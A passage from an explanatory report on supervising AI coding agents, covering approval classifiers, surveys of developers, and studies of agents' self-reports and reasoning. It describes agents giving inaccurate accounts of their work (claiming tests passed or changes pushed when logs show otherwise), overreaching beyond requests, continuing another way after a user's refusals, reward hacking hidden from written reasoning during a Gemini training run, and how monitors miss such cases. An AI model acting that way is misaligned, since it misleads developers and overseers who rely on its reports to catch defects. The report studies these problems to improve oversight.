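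The review has two stages. A quick check leans towards blocking, and a slower check re-examines whatever the first one flagged, reasoning before it answers. Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
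| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, 200 harmless actions would lead to 17 wrong refusals with the quick check and about one with both stages. However, using both stages also lets more overreach through. The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

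The value of auto mode depends on what it replaces. It stops 83% of overreaching actions, which is a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but Anthropic concedes in its March post that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people read requests that carefully. Auto mode reviewed the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers, and the published totals give the full breakdown.

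| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, and requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more. This is striking evidence against routine approval prompts, but the commands were obviously dangerous and the testers had nothing at stake, so it doesn't show that a careful engineer's review would add so little when changing a live system. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes of that kind.

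Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm. The percentages also don't measure how common such harm is across all sessions. Company users who adopted auto mode reportedly ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), but the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

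On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In late September, *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it as the general default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. In October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The February figures are therefore out of date. Beginners now see hardly any approval prompts from the start, so automatic approval is no longer a sign of experience or trust.

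The safety figures do not measure every drawback of the change. According to the documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The February study described those stops as an important kind of oversight, and the agent made them more often than people interrupted it.

The other drawback is that auto mode can let ordinary mistakes through. The date-fixing agent from the introduction edited a shared function and rewrote a failing test, both inside the project folder. Auto mode would allow both edits because neither is the kind of danger the classifier checks for. Under the old default, the developer would at least have seen a prompt showing the change to the test. They might well have approved it without reading it, but without the prompt they have to find the change when they review the finished work.

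### Auto-review in Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has arrived at much the same design and made it the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a small model that judges an action by its possible consequences and by whether the user's request justifies it. When a command alone doesn't settle the matter, the model can open files in the project before deciding. As in Claude Code, a refusal goes back to the agent with an explanation. (OpenAI's Codex has a separate feature that is also called Auto-review.)

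Lists of permitted commands and a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, already handle most actions. Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Gomes and McPeak compare this with the experience of some business customers, who had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

That comparison is loose because one figure counts chats and the other counts actions. They are also not enough to confirm Gomes and McPeak's report that the agent usually recovers from a refusal without help. If a chat contained two reviewed actions, each with a 4% chance of a block, about 8% of chats would include a block, and a 7% interruption rate would mean that nearly every block reached the user. If chats typically contained ten reviewed actions, about a third would include a block, and the same interruption rate would mean that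 the agent resolved most of them without help.

Cursor's 4% counts every block, including justified ones, as a share of the actions that reach its classifier, while Anthropic's 0.4% counts only harmless actions blocked by mistake. The figures therefore don't show that Cursor's classifier is ten times as strict. Cursor tested its classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions, along with invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate. Their figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts people. A buyer would also need to know how often it lets dangerous actions through.

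### How practitioners decide what to allow

Usage data record what people clicked but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents judged permission requests mainly by what the agent could access, what might go wrong and whether the action suited the task.

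| Response | Circumstance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98% |
| More likely to allow | An isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to allow | Access with clear limits | 81% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69% |
| Less likely to allow | An action that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
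| Would never allow | Full administrator rights | 56% |

These criteria are sensible and resemble the ones the classifiers apply, but people do not always apply them. Just under half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third of respondents had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants, since the user may only be tired or facing a deadline.

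In the same survey, 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, yet only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. The testers had little at stake, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The survey respondents were volunteers, many from online communities about AI agents, who described their own habits, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

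About half the respondents limit their agents in advance, which could reduce the constant prompts. In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. But the rules they wrote blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automatic review. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions.

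The agent's displayed reasoning is meant to help with such decisions, and 67% of the survey respondents said they check the reasoning, logs or other records of the agent's steps. But 42% sometimes skip the reasoning or stop reading it early because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of text. One interviewee felt that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another said the reasoning disappeared once the final answer arrived. An agent's account of its work can be misleading, so skipping it may lose less than it seems to. But a developer who skips it and also approves by default has very little information for judging what the agent does.

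Many of the same people want more records. In the survey, 58% asked for a lasting log of the agent's actions, and 46% wanted to see more clearly which files and other resources it had used. The two findings are compatible if people want records to consult when a problem arises rather than more to read while the agent works. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should make important actions more prominent and show in each prompt whether the user could undo the action.

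They also found that a refusal can be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, and auto mode depends on it doing so. But someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean that the agent should not use the password at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

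Claude Code's auto mode partly allows this. If the user writes "don't push", meaning don't upload the changes, the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the ban. But the ban exists only in the conversation and can disappear when the harness shortens a long session to save space. Anthropic advises users to write a fixed rule in the settings for anything that must hold throughout.

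## Coding agents' accounts of their own work

With automatic approval, many developers have little to read until the agent's final message. A message such as "Fixed the date format; all tests pass" may be the only account of the work they see, and it doesn't mention that the agent rewrote a test. They could open the trace, but Magentic-UI's users found long traces tiring and often missed the errors in them. Developers therefore depend heavily on what agents include in their self-reports.

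### The plan, the log and the report

A coding agent can leave behind a plan, a log and a self-report. The plan sets out the steps the agent intends to take, as ordinary text or a task list. The log lists the agent's tool calls in order, with the target of each. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, but the harness records the log as it executes the calls. If the agent claims it ran the tests when it didn't, the log will contain no test run.

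Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these records in a public collection of 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the sessions. Their first measure, omission, is the share of actions that no claim in the report refers to:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions that a claim refers to}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

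The date-fixing agent made about fifteen tool calls, but its report contains only two claims, one about the edit to the date function and one about the last test run. Omission is therefore about $1 - 2/15$, or 87%. The thirteen or so omitted actions include rewriting the test.

In the real sessions, the reports omitted 90.6% of actions on average, mentioning about one in eleven. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. The lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction of the log.

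Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims cover at most 7% of such a log, even if one of them describes many actions, such as "updated all 39 files". On the second measure, a reader who correctly listed four of the 59 actions and nothing else would score about 0.13. A report that listed every action would be as long as the log and no easier to read.

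An account can also omit actions without being false, and many of the missing actions are probably searches and file reads that the developer doesn't need to know about. In the date example, one of the thirteen omitted actions matters, and neither measure distinguishes it from the other twelve.

The more useful finding is that a thin report is not a warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in the rest. (The paper's abstract says that omission did not depend on later correction at all, but its results section finds this small and statistically significant difference.)

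### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. On average, they abandoned 28% of the steps they had stated, and sessions with larger departures were no more likely to need correction later. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the report then describes the plan or the work. They converted each record into a sequence of six action types and calculated a repair index:

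$$\text{repair} = \frac{LCS(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Here $R$ is the report, $P$ the plan and $L$ the log. $LCS$ is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than the log. Divergence, the distance between plan and execution, is $1 - LCS(P,L)/|P|$.

Suppose the date-fixing agent plans to read the code, write a change and run the tests. Afterwards it reports that it changed the function and that all tests pass. This report counts as "write, run". The table lists the main steps of two possible runs.

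| Log | Divergence | Report's fit with the plan | Report's fit with the log | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, write, run, write, run | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Read, write, read, write | 0.33 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |

In the second run the agent never ran the tests, so its report describes the plan more closely than the work.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero and 39% of sessions had a positive value, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), and where execution departed furthest from the plan, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log. The researchers interpret this as agents describing improvised work as if it had followed a plan, though they do not infer intent.

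Part of that correlation results from how the measures are calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so repair cannot be positive. Repair can become positive only as divergence rises.

The way steps were classified may also contribute to the measured drift. The researchers classified plans and reports by their wording, but tool calls by the tool and command. In one of their examples, searching test files counts as running commands, although other searches count as reading. An agent that planned to search the tests, searched them and said so could therefore be recorded as showing both divergence and repair, even though it followed its plan. The drift may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

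### Claims without support in the log

The examples the researchers checked by hand are easier to interpret. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed, but the log contained only file reads and searches. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log ended with a check of what had changed. In a third, the agent announced a new pull request when it had only inspected existing work. Other claims were accurate, including one that the agent had posted a review comment.

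The study does not establish how common false claims are. A language model compared the claims with logs and classified 35% as unsupported, but it failed validation. On 99 claims that the researchers also coded by hand, the model's classifications matched theirs only 56% of the time. The model classified 67% of these claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35% figure. The hand-coded results can't show the overall rate either, because the sample included only claims that simple matching rules could not classify.

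About a third of all claims described outcomes, such as a fixed bug or passing tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the interface mark any such claim if the log contains no action that could have verified it. Checking the log for a test run would have exposed the first false report above, but it would not have helped with the date-fixing agent, whose tests ran and passed.

### Breakdowns that developers noticed

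False reports also show up in how developers respond to them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They looked for breakdowns, meaning points at which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. (More than a quarter of the sessions come from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

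GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and extracted possible breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded those the quotations did not support, which cut 29,896 candidates to 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled each breakdown with one or more forms, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Form of breakdown | Share | Example |
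|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27% | Built infinite scroll when the developer expected page links |
| Gave an inaccurate self-report | 23% | Declared a feature complete just before it failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 12% | Blamed old settings for errors in the project's own files |
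| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Changed a slide's layout when asked why it looked that way |
| Issued a faulty command | 3% | Used syntax that the developer's system did not accept |

In the third example, the agent gave an inaccurate report even though the developer had asked it to verify the task item by item. It replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked from end to end. When the developer tried the feature, it returned an error because the database lacked a required column. In more than a quarter of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken a constraint, for instance by stating that it had met a condition when it visibly had not.

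These figures imply about 3,600 inaccurate reports, or roughly one for every six sessions. This counts only reports that developers noticed and complained about in the chat. The data omit cases where a developer believed a false report or fixed the code without complaining, so the study gives no rate for silent defects. The same gap would arise wherever another agent, instead of a person, relies on the report.

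In 90.5% of the breakdowns, the agent wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which the agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed user data. The exact split is uncertain because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

Tang and colleagues warn that low damage does not mean the agents are safe, since developers often caught the problems early. Among breakdowns with a visible resolution, 91% needed the developer to push back, and agents corrected themselves in 3%. The study inflates the 91% figure by counting only breakdowns that involved a correction or complaint. But the warning still applies to agents that run for hours unmonitored.

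Breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of breakdowns. Inaccurate reports could still have become less common. For example, if breakdowns per message fell by half while the share of inaccurate reports rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports per message would fall by more than a third.

The evidence for the rise in inaccurate reports is also weaker than the evidence for the other trend. When Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either. Inaccurate reports made up a larger share of breakdowns in command-line sessions (27%) than in editors (20%), and command-line sessions became more common over the period, so the mix of tools may explain part of the trend. The researchers suggest that training rewards correct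 code more readily than honest reporting because tests can measure whether code is correct. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

### Checking what the agent treats as settled

A separate program can build an explanation from the agent's execution trace instead of relying on the agent's report. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares what an agent acts on with what it has evidence for.

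1. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time.
2. For each step of the trace, the model looks at the agent's next action and proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled.
3. It also proposes evidence for each requirement, separating the agent's own notes and inputs from what the tools returned. Every proposal must point to a specific place in the trace.
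4. Ordinary code discards proposals that point to the wrong kind of entry or to nothing, then compares commitment with evidence and labels any mismatch.
5. A language model turns the resulting record into a short explanation, under instructions to add nothing to it.

Suppose the developer had asked the date-fixing agent to put the day first on German invoices, leave other documents unchanged and make sure the tests pass. Each row of the table shows one moment in the run.

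| Requirement | Does the agent treat it as settled? | Evidence in its own notes | Evidence from tools | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German invoices show the day first | Yes, it moves on to the tests | Yes | Yes, a sample invoice reads 31.12.2026 | Fully grounded |
| Other documents stay unchanged | Yes, it says the work is finished | No | No | Ungrounded |
| The tests pass | No, it runs them again | No | Yes, the last run had no failures | Missed external evidence |

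The second row would help the developer look in the right place, because the shared date function also affects the accounting transfer. The third row shows wasted effort that poses no risk to the result.

The method would miss this problem if the agent had written "only invoices use this function" in its notes. The second row would then have evidence from the agent itself, so the method would label it "self-grounded" and count it as consistent, although the note is wrong. Green ticks in Magentic-UI's list of requirements could likewise rest on the agent's own account. Vineis and colleagues at least record the agent's evidence separately from other evidence, so an interface could highlight every requirement that rests only on the agent's own account.

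The method also depends on the list of requirements. If the developer had asked only for a new date format, the unchanged documents might never have become a requirement, and the method would then have had nothing to flag. The claim "The tests pass" could be fully grounded even though the agent had rewritten one of the tests. Vineis and colleagues say their method explains the process and does not judge whether the final answer is right.

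The evaluation covered 548 traces from three agents that answered questions, mostly with tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of the traces, a person built a reference record by hand. On average, the method reproduced 81.6% of the reference entries, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the whole record at once. One wrong detail invalidated an entry, and 74% of the one-step records scored zero. The model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small, so a stronger model might do better in a single step.

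The finished explanations differed less, but still clearly. Human evaluators judged all 32 explanations from the full method at least partly faithful to the trace, compared with only about half of those the model wrote directly from the trace. The full method did worst, scoring 64%, on traces that were mostly the agent's reasoning, with no explicit tool calls. The evaluation did not cover coding tasks or test whether readers caught more of the agents' mistakes.

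### Whether written reasoning explains behaviour

A trace shows that a coding agent rewrote a test, but the developer may also want to know why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An agent might write, "This test expects the old format, so I'll update it," which explains the edit if it reflects what led to it.

Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer. They change an input in a way that alters the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In early experiments, the reasoning often sounded convincing but did not mention it. More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, describes research at Google DeepMind that found written reasoning to be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task, as it may for a hard debugging problem. A justification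 written afterwards does not help the agent do the work, so there is less reason to expect it to be faithful.

Training can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, or earning a good score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

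Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

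Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who read only the reasoning would see slightly fewer mentions of shortcuts and conclude that the model had improved. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It may not have caused the extra shortcuts, since models can learn those from the task's rewards alone. This is one small run, but it shows how a penalty intended to improve behaviour can instead remove evidence of misbehaviour.

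Some models can also change what they write in their reasoning when asked. Cheng points out on the forum LessWrong that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on a benchmark of this ability than the other current models. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet. This ability makes it less reassuring when a model's reasoning shows no signs of a problem, though it does not prove that the model is hiding anything.

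### Explanations that persuade

A second model could explain the agent's actions, instead of relying on the agent's own account. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this with an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. At each step, a language model received the agent's estimates and action and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

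The researchers selected cases in which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction, although its own planner rated an opposite action as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and a Gemini model did so in 19. Their explanations typically presented the error as cautious spending, smoothing demand or following the forecast. The numbers in the explanations were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

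These rates of 80% to 95% are high partly because of the prompt. It asked why the agent chose the action, which implies that there was a good reason, and told the model to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. Raval and colleagues did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action was consistent with the data. They also did not record how they picked the 20 cases, and the models are old. The result is therefore more useful for designing prompts than for estimating how often current explainers fail. For example, a developer who asks a second model "Should the agent have rewritten this test?" allows it to answer no, whereas "Why did the agent rewrite this test?" invites it to justify the change.

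Persuasive explanations would do little harm if people could tell which ones were informative. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer a yes-or-no question. Participants first saw the model's answer to a related question, and in a second phase they also saw its explanation of that answer.

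| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose by more than one point, while accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 predictions in 700. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the increase in confidence. The results still resemble those from tests of Magentic-UI and HANSEL, where better displays raised people's confidence more clearly than their accuracy.

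Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. They could mislead when they included a plausible but irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Short factual questions are very different from a coding session, but a developer makes a similar inference when using an agent's explanation of one edit to predict how it will handle the next.

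Language models that took the same kind of prediction test gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The comparison is rough because the models could decline to guess and their tests covered more explained models. Still, it suggests that evaluations with AI judges may exaggerate how much explanations help human readers.

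### The case for readable reasoning

Unfaithful reasoning can still be worth reading. Even at the end of Google's training run, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, and a person or a second model could have caught them there. Some would have been hard to spot in the code alone. The difficulty lies in how to interpret silence. Suppose that 10% of runs contain a shortcut and that the reasoning never mentions one that did not happen. If the model keeps quiet about 11.2% of its shortcuts, the chance that a run with clean reasoning contains one is

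$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.112}{0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.112} \approx 1.2\%$$

At 36.4%, the chance is 3.9%, about three times as high. Clean reasoning lowers the risk in both cases, but by less after the penalty.

This is the main argument for leaving a model's reasoning out of training penalties. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. Under this policy, developers who see a model plan a shortcut in its reasoning have to detect the shortcut in the model's actions and penalise it there. This is harder than penalising the reasoning, but doing that could leave them with the same behaviour and less warning of it.

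Claude Code's auto mode is consistent with this, even though its classifier is not shown the agent's commentary. The classifier has to decide whether to permit an action, while a monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of trouble does not have to accept the agent's reasons. A sensible rule for both is that written reasoning may count against an action but should not be enough to approve it.

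Developers who use these agents often cannot apply the rule themselves. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests that the tools had stored a summary rather than the original reasoning. Companies that train and monitor the models can benefit from readable reasoning, but a developer with a 40-character summary still has to check the agent's work against the log.

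## Reviewing finished work that contains hidden defects

A developer who compares the date-fixing agent's work with its log will find the rewritten test, but the log contains no hint that the accounting transfer will break. Records of real sessions give no rate for such silent defects, so researchers have to plant some and count how many reviewers find.

### Six tasks with an unreliable agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly wrong in another and had a hidden defect in the third. The order varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

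Before submitting each task, participants had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The visibly wrong code failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem, while the silently defective code passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

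In the billing task, the agent had to calculate each member's total from a list of charges. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. The amounts below are invented.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
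| Approved charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

The second test checks a real requirement, but only the third exposes the fault. A reviewer who relies on testing has to think of trying a refund, notice that the total should be zero, correct the code and retest it. Reading the code closely could also reveal the fault.

### What reviewers found and how sure they were

Participants easily spotted the visible failures. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a recorded outcome, and the rate varied widely between tasks.

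| Task | Fault in the agent's code | Fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Tags | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again while sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed status instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
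| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Conflicts | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 |

The Conflicts fault was a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A different set of six defects could easily have produced an overall rate of 20% or 60%, so 39% is not an estimate of the share of silent defects that developers catch in general.

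Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that a defect remained. Of the 43 confidence ratings they gave on tasks where the defect survived, 34 (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results barely changed this. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated the thoroughness of their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

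Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Part of the difference must be the time participants needed to repair the code after finding the fault. Time alone doesn't explain success, since Billing took the least time and had the highest success rate, while Conflicts took longer and almost everyone failed.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The trend is statistically significant, but the exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who regularly delegate work to agents had apparently not learned to review it better, at least not in a way that carried over to these tasks.

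The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and several said the tasks felt low-stakes. They worked on single functions while wearing smart glasses that tracked their eyes, conditions unlike those of reviewing a change to a large system they know well. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong, far more than most developers would tolerate, and this probably made participants more suspicious than usual. No group wrote the code without an agent, so the experiment cannot show whether delegation made anyone worse at finding faults.

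### Where the reviews broke down

Most participants tried to check the work. Dissanayake and colleagues used each participant's messages, test runs and edits to record how far each of the 71 reviews got.

| How the review ended | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
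| Recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the fault another way | 2 |

Generic checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 29 of the 43 failed reviews, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. Some of them left this to the agent. One asked the agent to write the tests and then ran them, which helps only if the participant knows what the tests cover.

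Lack of effort is a less likely explanation for the five misread results, because these participants had the wrong output in front of them and didn't notice the error. In billing, that would mean seeing a total of 50 after a full refund and moving on.

Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checks in about 91% of reviews in both rounds, but in the second round more of those checks addressed a relevant risk, and participants recognised faults more often. Everyone received the feedback between rounds, so its effect can't be separated from that of practice.

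### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Several participants said that an obvious error made them suspicious of the agent's later work. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a brief return of attention that a single success can undo, though they call the evidence suggestive.

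This evidence is weaker than the large drop suggests. The 11 tasks came from only six people. The published rates also imply that participants fixed 14 silent defects after a visible failure, but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the warning had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. A correct result after a failure may make people unusually complacent, but six people who happened to do badly would produce the same pattern. The difference did remain after adjusting for task difficulty. Overall, participants were about as likely to fix silent defects after a visible failure as before one, which gives little reason to rely on failures to keep reviewers alert.

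### When people and AI do better together

Human reviewers missed 61% of the silent defects, but the code would have been worse without their review. Whether a person improves on an AI system depends on how good each of them is alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and in most of them people chose between fixed options with advice from an AI system.

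People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64, using the same Hedges' $g$ as the Magentic-UI studies) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g$ = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the difference.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
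|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so a person who overrides the AI either corrects an error or creates one. If people override a share $o$ of the AI's answers and a share $r$ of those overrides are right, then

$$\text{accuracy together} = \text{accuracy of the AI} + o\,(2r - 1)$$

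The person helps only if more than half of their overrides are right. The drop from 73% to 69% could happen if people overrode a fifth of the AI's answers and 40% of those overrides were right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI. The skill results in the silent-defect experiment fit this explanation, although that experiment did not measure how well participants would have done alone.

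*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI. It used AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the results, and by late October it covered 420 papers. As before, people with AI beat people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g$ = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone, so the second figure draws on much less evidence. Its confidence interval overlaps with the one from the earlier analysis, so the gap has not clearly widened. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so extraction errors could still affect the results.

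Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the update, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it explained itself. The larger gain could be because explanations help people judge the advice, or because they persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right, which would not help them catch a silent defect.

Dividing a task between people and AI looks more promising. In the update, combinations that did this performed better on both comparisons. The earlier analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was not significant. These findings are correlations across very different studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments.

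Unlike most of the tasks in these analyses, code review also lets people check their suspicions. A developer who doubts the refund logic can run a test, whereas someone who disagrees with an AI about a hotel review has only a competing opinion.

### Remedies and their cost in time

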